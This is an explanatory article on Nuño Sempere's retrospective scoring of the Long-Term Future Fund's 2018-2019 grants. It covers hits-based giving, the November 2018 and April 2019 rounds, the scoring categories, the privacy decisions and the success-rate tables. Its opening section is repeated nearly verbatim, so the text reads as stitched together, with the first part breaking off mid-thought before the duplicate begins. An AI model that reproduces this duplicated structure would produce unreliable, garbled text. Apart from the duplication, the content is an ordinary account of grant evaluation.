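# Nuño Sempere's Retrospective Evaluation of Long-Term Future Fund Grants

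## The fund, its early grants and why they were reviewed

In *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* (June 2021), Nuño Sempere assessed the results of grants that a small charitable fund had made about two years earlier. Of the 23 grants he scored, 11 had gone as well as expected or better, six had fallen short, and he found very little information about the other six. He summarized this as a "30 to 40% success rate", which is lower than the 48% that 11 out of 23 would give.

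The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) is part of EA Funds, a donation platform that opened in February 2017 and that the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) ran in the years covered here. Effective altruism (EA) is a movement of people who use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good with their money and time. Donors pay into a fund, and its managers decide who gets the money. The LTFF's managers are longtermist, meaning they believe that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. Many of their grants go to AI safety, the attempt to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, and to the communities that researchers in that field come from. Nobody will know for decades whether a workshop held in 2019 made the future safer, so anyone judging such a grant sooner has to look at earlier results, such as papers, events or careers.

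The usual defence of spending money this way is "hits-based giving", a phrase from Karnofsky, a co-founder of the large grantmaker Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving). In *Hits-based giving*, Karnofsky (2016) argued that a funder should be willing to back work that is more than 90% likely to fail, provided the expected value is high enough. He compared two imaginary grants of $1 million. One is certain to prevent 500 early deaths. The other has a 90% chance of achieving nothing and a 10% chance of preventing 5,000 early deaths. He counted the two as equally good, since a tenth of 5,000 is 500. He leaned towards risk because of past successes. The Rockefeller Foundation paid for the crop research behind the Green Revolution, and Katharine McCormick paid for the early research behind the contraceptive pill. One success of that size could make up for many failures.

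Karnofsky also argued that a hits-based funder should not insist on strong evidence before making a grant, nor expect to justify every grant fully in writing, and that it should sometimes fund friends of its staff, after disclosing the connection. This makes such a funder hard to check from outside. Most of its grants should disappoint even if it chooses well, and counting successes is not very informative without knowing how big the biggest were. Eight months after the essay appeared, Wildeford (2016) proposed a study to find out in *How many hits does hits-based giving get?* and offered $1,500 to whoever would carry it out.

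### From established organisations to speculative projects

Nick Beckstead, a program officer at Open Philanthropy, was at first the LTFF's only manager. He made one grant in 2017, of just under $15,000, to the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, and then none for more than a year. By July 2018 the fund held over $1 million. Gaensbauer (2018), in *The EA Community and Long-Term Future Funds Lack Transparency and Accountability*, complained that donors had been misled, because the fund's web page described a manager with a record of backing newer organisations, while Beckstead had announced in April that he would mostly support organisations he already knew.

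Beckstead had given his reasons in that April update. He lacked the time to vet unsolicited proposals from one or two people, and he thought careless vetting could do harm beyond wasting money. A weak project might represent important ideas badly, or it might continue after failing and keep a better one from replacing it. In his reply to Gaensbauer, he said he could make most of the grants he wanted through Open Philanthropy, which had far more to spend. He agreed that a manager with more time would probably be preferable.

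Beckstead then paid out all the money at once. The EA Meta Fund's *July 2018* (2018) write-up, which covered both funds he managed, lists four LTFF grants totalling $917,002. More than half, $488,994, went to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which does theoretical research on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend. The rest went to the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which runs workshops on reasoning, to the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, and to CEA for academic research on global priorities. Beckstead set the amounts roughly by number of staff and suggested spending the money on things that save staff time, such as better electronics or childcare. He referred readers to Open Philanthropy's pages for his opinion of each organisation. The write-up contains hardly any stated hopes for the grants that an evaluator could have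 compared with results two years later.

By November 2018 a committee had taken over. Its members included Helen Toner, Matt Wage, Alex Zhu and Oliver Habryka, who worked on the discussion site LessWrong. The committee made more grants, to smaller and more speculative projects, and explained its decisions at much greater length. The fund now felt to Sempere like "a different, more active beast". He took his sample from the committee's first two rounds.

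### The November 2018 and April 2019 rounds

The first of these was small and hurried. The committee wanted to finish before the year-end giving season, as the Long-Term Future Fund's *November 2018* (2018) announcement explains, and it left part of the available $120,000 or so unspent because it had no time to assess some promising applications properly. More than 50 smaller projects had applied. The page's header counts four grantees, but the text lists five awards:

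- $21,000 for the second year of a summer school on AI safety
- $20,000 to Ozzie Gooen for an online forecasting community
- about $4,500 for an informal AI safety meeting alongside NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference
- $40,000 to MIRI
- $10,000 to Ought, a nonprofit trying out alignment ideas in practical applications

The reasons given for each grant are a few sentences long. Ought, for example, received a small grant because it needed staff more than money, and the committee made the grant partly to signal what kind of organisation it would support.

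For the April 2019 round, an unexpected donation of about $715,000 led the committee to reopen applications for two weeks, and nearly 100 people and groups applied in all. The Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2019* (2019) announcement lists 21 paid grants. CFAR, MIRI and Ought received $250,000 in total, and the other 18 grants, of $10,000 to $70,000 each, went to individuals and small projects. Habryka later said that the committee began by scoring applications, but he worried that high total scores favoured grants that everyone found vaguely sensible and nobody was excited about. The committee then tried letting each member direct 15% of the budget largely on their own, unless a colleague objected. The two methods picked nearly the same grants.

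The managers recommended two further projects that CEA did not fund. One was Lauren Lee's work on burnout and productivity among people in the field, which CEA turned down first on legal grounds and then, after a revision, as outside the fund's historical scope. The other would give copies of *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a long piece of fan fiction meant to teach scientific thinking, to medallists at two mathematics olympiads. Private donors paid for both. Sempere seems to have counted them, because the number of grants in his review matches the announcements only if they are included:

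| | Grants | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| November 2018 awards | 5 | $95,500 |
| April 2019, paid by the fund | 21 | $875,150 |
| April 2019, recommended and privately funded | 2 | $48,000 |
| **Sum of the announcements** | **28** | **$1,018,650** |
| Scored by Sempere | 23 | $803,650 |
| Set aside by Sempere (conflict of interest) | 5 | $195,000 |
| **Sum in Sempere's review** | **28** | **$998,650** |

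The dollar totals differ by $20,000. Sempere published no list of the grants he scored, so the source of the gap is unclear.

Habryka wrote most of the April explanations and gave his doubts as well as his reasons. This makes the round unusually useful for a later evaluation, although it also shows how hard it can be to say what a grant was expected to achieve. Alex Turner, a doctoral student, received $30,000 to continue work on "impact measures", ways of defining how much an AI system changes its surroundings so that designers can limit those changes. Habryka admired Turner for studying the relevant mathematics, attacking open problems early and publishing his ideas for criticism. But he thought impact measures were very unlikely to bring much progress on the core problems of alignment, and he would probably not have recommended the grant without endorsements from researchers he trusted.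 If Turner then produced several good papers on impact measures, those researchers would have got what they hoped for, while Habryka might have been pleased mainly by the example this set.

The fund granted $25,000 to the AI Safety Camp, where aspiring researchers work in teams on a project and then meet for an intensive week or so. Former participants spoke well of the camps, but Habryka was not sure he had seen significant good outcomes from earlier years. He worried most about a serious personal conflict at a residential event, since reviews of past camps mentioned some. He still called the grant a good bet because its cost was small compared with the likely benefit.

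Metaculus, a website where people forecast world events, asked for $150,000 and got $70,000. It had about 10,000 registered users and more than 120,000 predictions, but nobody working on it full time, and Habryka expected it to struggle without someone who did. He hoped the money would help to hire that person, and said he could imagine recommending the full amount if a good candidate turned up. Whether Metaculus made the hire is a fairly definite outcome for a later reader to check.

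The largest grant, $150,000 to CFAR with no restriction on its use, is the oddest of the four to evaluate. Habryka thought CFAR's introductory workshops had done a great deal of good, but that this might not continue because all the founding staff had left and the remaining staff seemed less interested in the workshops. CFAR had skipped its autumn fundraiser while it looked into its own mistakes over a community dispute panel, and without a grant it might have had to lay off much of its staff. The immediate purpose was therefore to keep CFAR going until the next round, when Habryka planned to have a firmer view. He also disclosed that he was technically a CFAR employee, because CFAR provided LessWrong's administration.

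Other entries contain far less for an evaluator to use. Zhu recommended grants of $30,000 each to three independent researchers because he found each one's research direction promising and had learned a lot about AI safety from talking with them. He added, though, that researchers at MIRI would assess the quality of the grantees' work.

### Criticism, and the question of follow-up

The April announcement also appeared on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, where it drew well over 100 comments. Several readers, including some who disagreed with the choices, praised the openness of the explanations. The olympiad books drew the sharpest criticism. One commenter put the cost at $43 a copy and asked why the winners should not get a cheaper book that was actually about effective altruism, or a link to a free talk. The commenter thought the grant felt right to its sponsors but lacked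 the evidence and careful analysis that the movement advertises. Habryka answered that grantmakers should fund what they believe will work best, even when they cannot pass all their evidence on to others, a position close to Karnofsky's. A defender of the grant said that the aim was to help gifted students think well and independently, and that recruiting them to a movement would be the wrong goal.

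A second complaint, and to my mind the more serious one for anybody judging the fund's methods, concerned who gets funded.

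## The fund, its early grants and why they were reviewed

In June 2021, Nuño Sempere published *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, which examined how grants made by a small charitable fund about two years earlier had turned out. Of the 23 grants he scored, 11 had gone as well as expected or better, six had fallen short, and he found very little information about the other six. He summarized the results as a "30 to 40% success rate", which is lower than the roughly 48% given by counting 11 successes out of 23.

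The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) is part of EA Funds, a donation platform that opened in February 2017 and that the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) ran at the time. Effective altruism (EA) is a movement of people who try to use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good with their money and time. Donors pay into a fund, and its managers decide who gets the money. The LTFF's grantmaking is longtermist, meaning that it treats improving the long-term future as a key moral priority. Many of the grants go to AI safety, the attempt to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, and to the communities that researchers in that field come from. Nobody will know for decades whether a workshop in 2019 made the future safer, so anyone who wants to judge such a grant sooner has to look at more immediate results, such as papers, events or careers.

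The usual defence of spending money this way is "hits-based giving". Its classic statement is *Hits-based giving* (Karnofsky, 2016), by a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker since renamed Coefficient Giving. Karnofsky argued that a funder should be willing to back work that is more than 90% likely to fail, provided the expected value is high enough. He compared two imaginary grants of $1 million, one certain to prevent 500 early deaths and the other with a 90% chance of achieving nothing and a 10% chance of preventing 5,000. He counted them as equally promising because each would prevent 500 deaths on average. He favoured taking risks partly because of past successes in philanthropy. The Rockefeller Foundation paid for the crop research behind the Green Revolution, and Katharine McCormick paid for the early research behind the contraceptive pill. One success of that size could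 make up for many failures.

Karnofsky also concluded that a hits-based funder should not insist on strong evidence before making a grant, nor expect to justify every grant fully in writing, and that it should sometimes fund friends of its own staff, after disclosing the connection. This makes such a funder hard to check from outside. Most of its grants may disappoint even if it chooses well, and one learns little from counting successes without knowing how big the biggest were. In *How many hits does hits-based giving get?*, published eight months after the essay, Wildeford (2016) proposed a study to find out and offered $1,500 for carrying it out.

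### From established organisations to speculative projects

At first the LTFF had a single manager, Nick Beckstead, who was also a program officer at Open Philanthropy. In 2017 he granted a little under $15,000 to the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, then made no grants for more than a year. By July 2018 the fund held over $1 million. In *The EA Community and Long-Term Future Funds Lack Transparency and Accountability*, Gaensbauer (2018) complained that the fund was not operating as it had led donors to expect. The fund's web page described a manager with a record of backing newer organisations, but Beckstead had announced in April that he would mostly support organisations he already knew.

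Beckstead had given his reasons in that April update. He lacked the time to vet unsolicited proposals from one or two people, and he thought careless vetting could cause harm as well as waste money. A weak project might represent important ideas badly, or continue after failing and keep a better one from taking its place. In his reply to Gaensbauer, he added that he could make most of the grants he wanted through Open Philanthropy, which had more to spend, and agreed that a manager with more time would probably be preferable.

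Beckstead then paid out all the money at once. The EA Meta Fund's *July 2018* (2018) write-up, which covered both funds he managed, lists four LTFF grants totalling $917,002. More than half, $488,994, went to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which does theoretical research on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend. The rest went to the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which runs workshops on reasoning, to the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, and to CEA itself for academic research on global priorities. Beckstead set the amounts roughly by number of staff and suggested spending the money on things that save staff time, such as better electronics or childcare. He referred readers to Open Philanthropy's pages for his opinion of each organisation. He wrote hardly anything about what he hoped the grants would achieve, so an evaluator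 two years later would have had little to compare with the results.

By November 2018 a committee had taken over the fund. Its members included Helen Toner, Matt Wage, Alex Zhu and Oliver Habryka, who worked on the discussion site LessWrong. They made more grants, generally to more speculative projects, and came to explain them at much greater length. The fund now felt to Sempere like "a different, more active beast". He took his sample from the committee's first two rounds.

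### The November 2018 and April 2019 rounds

The November round was small and hurried. The committee wanted to finish before the year-end giving season, as the Long-Term Future Fund's *November 2018* (2018) announcement explains, and it left part of the available $120,000 or so unspent because it had no time to assess some promising applications properly. More than 50 smaller projects had applied. The page's header counts four grantees, but the text lists five awards:

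- $21,000 for the second year of a summer school on AI safety
- $20,000 to Ozzie Gooen for an online forecasting community
- about $4,500 for an informal AI safety meeting alongside NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference
- $40,000 to MIRI
- $10,000 to Ought, a nonprofit trying out alignment ideas in practical applications

The reasons given for each grant are a few sentences long. For example, Ought received little because it needed staff more than money, and the committee meant the grant partly to signal the kind of organisation it would support.

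For the April 2019 round, an unexpected donation of about $715,000 led the committee to reopen applications for two weeks, and it received nearly 100. The Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2019* (2019) announcement lists 21 paid grants. CFAR, MIRI and Ought received $250,000 in total, and the other 18 grants, of $10,000 to $70,000 each, went to individuals and small projects. According to Habryka's later account, the committee began by scoring applications, but he worried that this favoured grants that everyone found vaguely sensible and nobody was excited about. The committee then tried letting each member direct 15% of the budget largely on their own, unless a colleague objected. The two methods led to nearly the same grants.

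The managers recommended two further projects that CEA did not fund. One was Lauren Lee's work on burnout and productivity among people in the field, which CEA turned down first on legal grounds and then, after a revision, as outside the fund's historical scope. The other would give copies of *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a long work of fan fiction that sets out to teach scientific thinking, to medallists at two mathematics olympiads. Private donors paid for both. Sempere seems to have counted them, because the number of grants in his review matches the announcements only if one includes these two:

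| | Grants | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| November 2018 awards | 5 | $95,500 |
| April 2019, paid by the fund | 21 | $875,150 |
| April 2019, recommended and privately funded | 2 | $48,000 |
| Sum of the announcements | 28 | $1,018,650 |
| Grants Sempere scored | 23 | $803,650 |
| Grants Sempere set aside (perceived conflict of interest) | 5 | $195,000 |
| Sum in Sempere's review | 28 | $998,650 |

The dollar totals differ by $20,000. Sempere published no list of the grants he scored, so the source of the gap is unclear.

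Habryka wrote most of the April explanations and included his doubts along with his reasons. This makes the round unusually well suited to later evaluation, though it also shows how hard it can be to say what a grant was supposed to achieve. Alex Turner, a doctoral student, received $30,000 to continue work that began with "impact measures", ways of defining how much an AI system changes its surroundings so that designers can limit it. Habryka admired how Turner had studied the relevant mathematics, started on open problems early and published his ideas for criticism. But he thought impact measures were very unlikely to bring much progress on the core problems of alignment, and he doubted he would have recommended the grant without endorsements from researchers he trusted. If Turner then produced a series of good papers on impact measures, those researchers would have got what they hoped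 for, while Habryka might have been pleased mainly by the example it set.

The fund granted $25,000 to the AI Safety Camp, where aspiring researchers work in teams online and then meet for nine days. Former participants spoke well of the camps, but Habryka was not sure he had seen significant good outcomes from earlier years. He worried most about a serious personal conflict at a residential event, since reviews of past camps mentioned some. He still called the grant a good bet because the cost was small compared with the likely benefit.

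Metaculus, a website where people forecast world events, asked for $150,000 and got $70,000. It had about 10,000 registered users and more than 120,000 predictions, but nobody worked on it full time, and Habryka expected it to struggle without someone who did. He hoped the money would help to hire that person, and said he could imagine recommending the full amount if a good candidate turned up. Whether Metaculus made the hire is a fairly definite outcome for a later reader to check.

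The largest grant, an unrestricted $150,000 to CFAR, is harder to evaluate. Habryka credited CFAR's introductory workshops with a great deal of past good, but thought this might not continue because the founding staff had left and those who remained seemed less interested in the workshops. CFAR had also skipped its autumn fundraiser while it looked into its own mistakes over a community dispute panel, and Habryka thought that without a grant it might well have to lay off much of its staff. The grant's immediate purpose was to keep CFAR going until the next round, when he planned to have a firmer view. He disclosed that he was technically a CFAR employee, because CFAR gave LessWrong operational support.

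Other entries give an evaluator far less information. Zhu recommended $30,000 each for three independent researchers because he found each person's research direction promising and had learned a lot about AI safety from talking with them. He added, though, that researchers at MIRI would assess the quality of their work.

### Criticism, and the question of follow-up

The April announcement also appeared on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, where it drew more than 180 comments. Several readers praised how open the explanations were, including one who disagreed with some of the choices. The olympiad books drew the sharpest criticism. One commenter put the cost at $43 a copy and asked why the winners should not get a cheaper book that was actually about effective altruism, or a link to a free talk. The commenter thought a newcomer who saw this grant would rightly doubt that the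 movement demanded more rigour than other charities. Habryka answered that grantmakers should fund what they believe will work best, even when they cannot share all their evidence, which is close to Karnofsky's position. A defender of the grant said the aim was to help gifted students think well and independently, and that nobody should be trying to recruit them to a movement.

Critics also objected to the fund's methods. Habryka had said that he passed over some applications with good plans because he could not assess the applicant in the time he had, and that this probably favoured people the committee already knew. Critics replied that a fund should not hire managers who lack the time to vet strangers. Habryka estimated that such vetting would take five to ten extra hours per applicant, or 250 to 500 hours for the round. The committee had so far spent about 80 hours on the whole round.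 He also said that he had never dealt directly with about six of the 14 grantees he wrote up.

One commenter who had read the whole thread found only one concrete suggestion in it, that the fund should follow up with its grantees later and publish what it learned. Another reader asked whether the fund planned to do this and what success would look like for each grant. Habryka replied that he would like to do follow-ups, but that the fund was short of time and solid ones needed continuous engagement. He said the fund might one day employ someone half-time to do them. For now, he would look closely at past results when a grantee applied for more money. He expected many to reapply, and he thought he would evaluate results better when a real decision depended on it.

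That plan had a gap, because people whose projects have failed, or who have left the field, have the least reason to apply again. A funder who checks only repeat applicants will therefore tend to see its more successful grants. By the end of 2020 the LTFF had made further grants to six of the 21 recipients in the April round: Turner, MIRI, Metaculus, the AI Safety Camp, the AI forecasting researcher Tegan McCaslin and the video maker Robert Miles. Others may have applied without success. Even so, a good part of the round could have gone unreviewed, and donors would not necessarily hear what the committee did learn.

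### Gooen's suggestion

The idea of evaluating the LTFF's past grants came from one of its grantees, Ozzie Gooen. He had built Guesstimate, a spreadsheet in which every cell holds a probability distribution, and was developing a forecasting application called Foretold. The LTFF gave him $20,000 in November 2018 and $70,000 the following April. In the application that the LTFF quoted in April, he wrote that he hoped to eventually set up evaluation procedures for many projects, including his own. Two years later, he and Sempere, a researcher, were exploring whether effective altruist projects could have more evaluations, and Gooen suggested the LTFF's past grants as a trial.

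Sempere explained that the grants suited the purpose because the grantees had passed a fairly high bar and the grants were cleanly delimited. Each had a named recipient, a sum and a short description of the project. The two rounds he chose had also given grantees at least two years to produce something an outsider could find. The next round, for which the Long-Term Future Fund's *August 2019* (2019) announcement lists 13 grants worth $415,697, fell just short of two years. Sempere worked mostly from public information, partly to save effort and partly because he and Gooen wanted to know how much one could discover that way. He was surprised that neither the fund nor any of its large donors had already done something similar.

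Gooen had received $90,000 from the LTFF in the rounds under review, and Sempere had received $41,337 from the fund in November 2020. Sempere left five grants unscored because of a perceived conflict of interest, but he did not say which ones.

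## How each grant was scored

Sempere took the grants one at a time. He read the fund's published reasons for making a grant, ran a brief search for the grantee on Google, LessWrong and the EA Forum, and judged from the results how the project had gone. He then put the grant in one of five categories:

- more successful than expected
- as successful as expected
- not as successful as hoped for
- not successful
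- very little information

Sempere wanted "80% of value in 20% of the time", since an evaluation like this could take almost any amount of effort. He consulted few other people and did not interview the grantees systematically, though he wrote to at least one and followed up on some others. He never saw the applications, and he suspected that the fund's managers sometimes knew more than they had published.

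Some grant write-ups gave Sempere more to judge by than others. Habryka quoted many of the April applications at length, so Sempere could read at least part of what those applicants had promised. Other write-ups were only a few lines long. Matt Wage wrote in the April announcement that Shahar Avin's $40,000 grant would help Avin hire a research assistant and pay other research expenses, that Wage thought well of his earlier work, and that several people Wage trusted had recommended the grant. A later reader could perhaps find out whether Avin hired anyone, but Wage did not describe what research would have made the grant a success.

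Many grantees also had little presence online. Sempere was at first inclined to think their projects had failed, but when he followed up on some of them, he learned that they had produced work that was unpublished, hard to find or hard for an outsider to assess. The category "very little information" therefore describes how much evidence he had, unlike the other four, which describe his opinion of the grant.

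### What "expected" meant

Sempere judged each grant on its own terms, asking whether it had achieved the purpose in its published rationale, or something similarly valuable if the plan had changed. Ideally he would have measured something like units of value per dollar, but he thought that impractical for grants of different sizes in different fields. One commenter found the results hard to interpret and asked whose expectations Sempere had used, which might have been the fund's when it made the grant, his own, or those one would have of longtermist donations in general. Sempere agreed that this was tricky.

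The allowance for changed plans was sensible because the fund had encouraged flexibility. For example, Connor Flexman received $20,000 for research with John Salvatier. Salvatier had asked for money to hire Flexman, but Habryka gave it to Flexman directly so that he could move to other research if the collaboration did not suit him.

A grant could have two purposes from the start. Tegan McCaslin applied for $30,000 to research AI forecasting and strategy. In the Long-Term Future Fund's announcement, Habryka explained that his main reason for recommending the grant was to give her time to find the right position after leaving the research group AI Impacts. Someone who found a good job on such a grant but published nothing would have fulfilled Habryka's main purpose but not the one in the application.

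The category names are also hard to interpret because people can hope for much more than they expect. If a manager backs a project with a 10% chance of great success and it fails, the manager expected that result, but "not successful" would be the natural label. Habryka also expressed his confidence in words rather than numbers. He was "pretty confident" that Robert Miles's grant was a good idea and recommended Flexman's with more hesitation than most. Given Sempere's answer to the commenter, "as successful as expected" seems to mean roughly that the grantee did what the grant was for.

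This standard leaves out the size of the result. Alex Lintz received $17,900 for a two-day workshop to help people enter AI governance careers. MIRI received $50,000 towards research that Habryka compared with the work of Turing and Shannon. If both grants achieved their purposes, they would belong in the same category, although one result would be vastly more important. A commenter pointed out that the published scores were consistent with a single grant producing 99% of the impact, and that it could even be one Sempere had labelled "not as successful as hoped for". Another wanted a category for extreme successes, because a hits-based fund might need only one. Sempere said he would also want more categories, and that ignoring total value was one of the things he liked least about his post.

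The standard accounts for cost only indirectly, if a grant's stated purpose was in proportion to the money. It also ignores what would have happened without the grant. Habryka kept MIRI's grant small because its funding was already solid and he thought extra money would do less good there. MIRI could have had two excellent years even if the LTFF's $50,000 made little difference. CFAR might have laid off much of its staff without its grant, so the money could have mattered a great deal even if its later work was mediocre.

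### Robert Miles's videos

Sempere published his reasoning for two grants. One went to Robert Miles, who received $39,000 to make videos explaining AI alignment. The Long-Term Future Fund said that videos on his YouTube channel averaged about 20,000 views at the time. Sempere found that the nine videos Miles had made in the two years since averaged 107,000. Assuming the fund made Miles one grant a year, Sempere put the cost at 7 cents a view, which he considered very cheap. He rated the grant "more successful than expected".

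His figure is slightly off, but not by enough to affect the rating. Nine videos with 107,000 views each total about 963,000 views. One grant of $39,000 works out at 4 cents a view, and two grants of that size at 8 cents.

Sempere added that Miles was also getting about $12,000 a year from supporters on Patreon, and probably some advertising income, so the fund could not claim all the credit. He referred to the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing the credit for a joint result. It gives each contributor the average of what they add across every possible order of joining. If Miles, the LTFF and the Patreon supporters were all indispensable, whoever joined last would add the entire result, so each would get a third of the credit, and the fund would have paid about 24 cents per view credited to it. Sempere thought that even 30 cents would be pretty cheap.

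The value of the views is less clear. Miles had written in his application that he wanted to show technically minded young people that AI safety was a real field with hard open problems and jobs. He also hoped to give others in the field explanations they could share, and to push himself towards becoming a technical researcher. Habryka liked that Miles was trying to interest future researchers and not simply to reach the largest possible audience. Sempere acknowledged that view counts measure only audience size. He thought the grant's value probably depended on whether the videos produced researchers, donors or some broader change in society, which was still uncertain and hard to measure.

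The counts also don't measure how much of the growth was due to the grant. Miles's guest videos on Computerphile, an established channel, were often getting more than 100,000 views before the LTFF funded him. His own channel might have grown a good deal without the money, though perhaps with fewer videos.

### The Moscow community hub

Vyacheslav Matyuhin received $50,000 for Kocherga, a venue in Moscow where visitors paid by the minute and could attend events on rationality. In the application, his team planned to hire two more people, start new events and working groups, build a community website and improve its workshops. They needed to cover their costs until Kocherga became profitable. Habryka hoped the grant would also bring more talented people and ideas from Russia to groups elsewhere working on the long-term future.

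Sempere found this grant "difficult to evaluate for a non-Russian" and relied mostly on what Matyuhin told him. Matyuhin reported that the grant had kept Kocherga running until 2020, when Kocherga became financially independent. It had since moved online and held 8 to 12 events a week with 100 to 120 registrations, and had run some paid training. Sempere noted that the main organiser had been somewhat burnt out but was feeling more optimistic about the project. Sempere thought the case for Kocherga's impact was about the same as three years earlier, and rated the grant "as successful as expected".

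*Rationalist Community Hub in Moscow*, a report Matyuhin published in 2018 while appealing for donations, provides a comparison for some of this. Kocherga was then holding 40 to 50 events a month, or about 9 to 12 a week, so its activity had stayed level. It was also losing $1,000 to $3,000 a month, Matyuhin had been covering most of the losses from his savings, and he had two or three months' cash left. At that rate, $50,000 would have covered the losses for at least 16 months, so the grant could plausibly have kept Kocherga open into 2020. Habryka, though, had described the venue as financially self-sustaining. If he was right, Kocherga needed the grant less than Matyuhin's account suggests.

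The team had also applied for funding to do more than survive. Sempere's published notes do not cover the two hires, the working groups or any movement of people from Russia to other communities. He may have looked into these things, but readers cannot tell how much they affected the score.

The rating describes the situation in mid-2021. About six years after the 2018 report, a reader asked in the comments whether Kocherga was still active. Someone replied that it had closed its physical space during the pandemic, continued online for two years, and become mostly inactive after the war in Ukraine began and its organiser left the country.

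### Conflicts of interest

Besides grants with perceived conflicts of interest, Sempere left unscored any grant where he had personal information about the grantees that people had given him without thinking he might one day evaluate them. Those cases are presumably among the five grants he set aside, since no others seem to be missing. His work with Gooen, himself a grantee, was one obvious reason for care. The drawback of this precaution is that an evaluator often knows most about the people he is closest to.

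Leaving out grantees does not address Sempere's own tie to the fund. His LTFF grant was for a year of independent research, partly with Gooen on forecasting and partly with the researcher Phil Trammell on when philanthropists should spend their money. Wage, who had also been on the committee for both rounds under review, wrote up the grant in a report by the Long-Term Future Fund (2020). The year had probably not ended when Sempere published his evaluation. An evaluator who might apply again has some reason to judge a funder kindly. Any such influence on Sempere is hard to see in his summary, which gives a lower success rate than his own count does.

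The head of EA Funds thanked Sempere in the comments and was keen to pay for more such evaluations, but worried about rewarding people for writing what the fund wanted to hear. One idea was to pay $2,000 for any review that got more than 120 karma (the forum's measure of readers' votes), whatever its findings, though the head of EA Funds admitted that people could game this.

### Why most of the scores stayed private

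Sempere wrote a longer version that covers the grants one by one and gives his evidence and reasoning. He shared it with some of the fund's managers, and some of them found it at least somewhat useful. In a separate post, *What should the norms around privacy and evaluation in the EA community be?*, he listed five ways he could have published the work:

1. all the evaluations, including the negative ones
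2. all except the most embarrassing, with the summary
3. only the positive ones, with the summary
4. two evaluations, one of a fairly public figure and one of somebody who had given permission, with the summary
5. the summary alone

He chose the fourth because it seemed the least risky. He expected some grantees to find a public evaluation unfair, stressful or intrusive. Researchers who had produced nothing might already feel bad about it, and other people might treat them worse after a negative review. He thought most of them had taken risky bets with a high expected value and did not deserve to suffer for having lost. His judgements were also fairly speculative, and a mistake could do someone disproportionate harm. The second and third options would not have protected people very well, because the fund had published the names of its grantees and readers could have worked out who was missing.

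Because of this choice, outsiders cannot check the scores. Sempere accepted that fuller publication would give readers a better understanding of the fund, if his evaluations were right, and let them point out his errors. One commenter said that a success rate meant little to readers who could not see what Sempere had classed as a failure. The two published examples are both in the top two categories, so readers cannot tell where he drew the line between "not as successful as hoped for" and "not successful".

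A commenter who was involved in the project and had read the full version found few of the results surprising, and thought that regular readers of LessWrong and the EA Forum could go through the list of grantees and reach a roughly similar view. This is indirect evidence that the scores were not eccentric, but it also means that they may partly reflect how visible each grantee was on those two sites.

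Sempere's question about privacy drew several proposals. One was to let grantees veto publication, and to report only whether a vetoed evaluation was positive or negative. Another was to remove names, although a grant for AI alignment videos would be easy to recognise even without a name. One commenter feared that public reviews would discourage applications, especially to the LTFF, whose speculative projects can look like wasted money to outsiders when they fail. Another pointed out that a person criticised alongside 19 others is less exposed than one criticised alone.

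Sempere had also asked whether evaluators should first show a draft to the people they were evaluating. An experienced reviewer recommended it, since organisations care about small factual errors and will use them to discredit a review, but agreed that it took a lot of time. The reviewer didn't think evaluators had to print the organisation's reply in full. Both thought it was fair to evaluate organisations that asked the public for money, though the reviewer was unsure whether this extended to those who only got money from a fund like the LTFF.

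The most substantial disagreement was about what to write when a search finds nothing. One commenter argued that the responsible conclusion is "it's unclear what happened", even for a project that should have had public results, since somebody paid to write a book, for example, might have fallen ill. Sempere replied that finding nothing is evidence of failure, because most failures leave nothing online while many successes get a post. As an example with invented numbers, suppose that half of all projects succeed, and that 70% of the successes but only 20% of the failures leave something online. Out of 100 projects, 55 would leave nothing, and 15 of those would be successes, so finding nothing would lower the chance that a project had succeeded from 50% to about 27%.

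Sempere also cautioned that foundational research leaves much less to find than a conference does, and that marking people down for a lack of information could push them towards work that is easy to display. The commenter accepted the reasoning about probabilities but distinguished what an evaluator privately believes from what is fair to publish about a named person. If many grants in one round lacked information, that would justify a negative judgement of the round. Sempere's separate category for grants with very little information is consistent with the commenter's distinction, whatever he privately thought of those grants.

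The later *Review of past grants* names Lone Pine Games, a company that EA Funds had granted $100,000 in July 2022 for a video game about the difficulty of building an AI that lets people switch it off. Almost two years after the grant, the reviewer could find no mention of the game online except on the EA Funds page. Sempere had the same kind of evidence about several grantees but chose not to name them.

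The LTFF itself was giving grantees more privacy. It already let them see its write-ups before publication, and in November 2020 it made its first anonymous grant, of up to $40,000, to a doctoral student working on AI safety. The fund recognised that anonymity made it harder for donors to hold it to account, so it asked an outside researcher, Rohin Shah, to check the decision. EA Funds later let all its grantees opt out of public reports. One commenter on the announcement, *Public reports are now optional for EA Funds grantees*, wanted at least to see totals for each type of grant, since some types would make them less willing to donate. Asya Bergal, an LTFF manager, liked the idea but wanted grantees to be able to stay out of even very broad categories. Sempere's method began with reading the fund's reasons for making a grant, which an outside evaluator could not do if the grant had no public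 report.

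## What success rates the scores give

Sempere kept most of the individual scores private, but he published the number of grants in each category and the money that went to them:

| Category | Funding | Share of funding | Grants | Share of grants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | $178,500 | 22% | 6 | 26% |
| As successful as expected | $147,250 | 18% | 5 | 22% |
| Not as successful as hoped for | $80,000 | 10% | 3 | 13% |
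| Not successful | $110,000 | 14% | 3 | 13% |
| Very little information | $287,900 | 36% | 6 | 26% |
| Total | $803,650 | 100% | 23 | 100% |

To get a success rate from this, one has to decide which categories count as success and what to do about the six grants with very little information. The obvious choice is to count the top two categories, which gives 11 of 23, or 48%. But that treats all six unknown grants as failures. Leaving them out gives 11 of 17, or 65%, and if all six had in fact succeeded, the rate would be 17 of 23, or 74%. Other definitions give still other rates:

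| Counted as success | Out of | By number | By money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top two categories and all unknowns | 23 scored grants | 17 (74%) | 76% |
| Top two categories | 17 grants with a known result | 11 (65%) | 63% |
| Top two categories | 23 scored grants | 11 (48%) | 41% |
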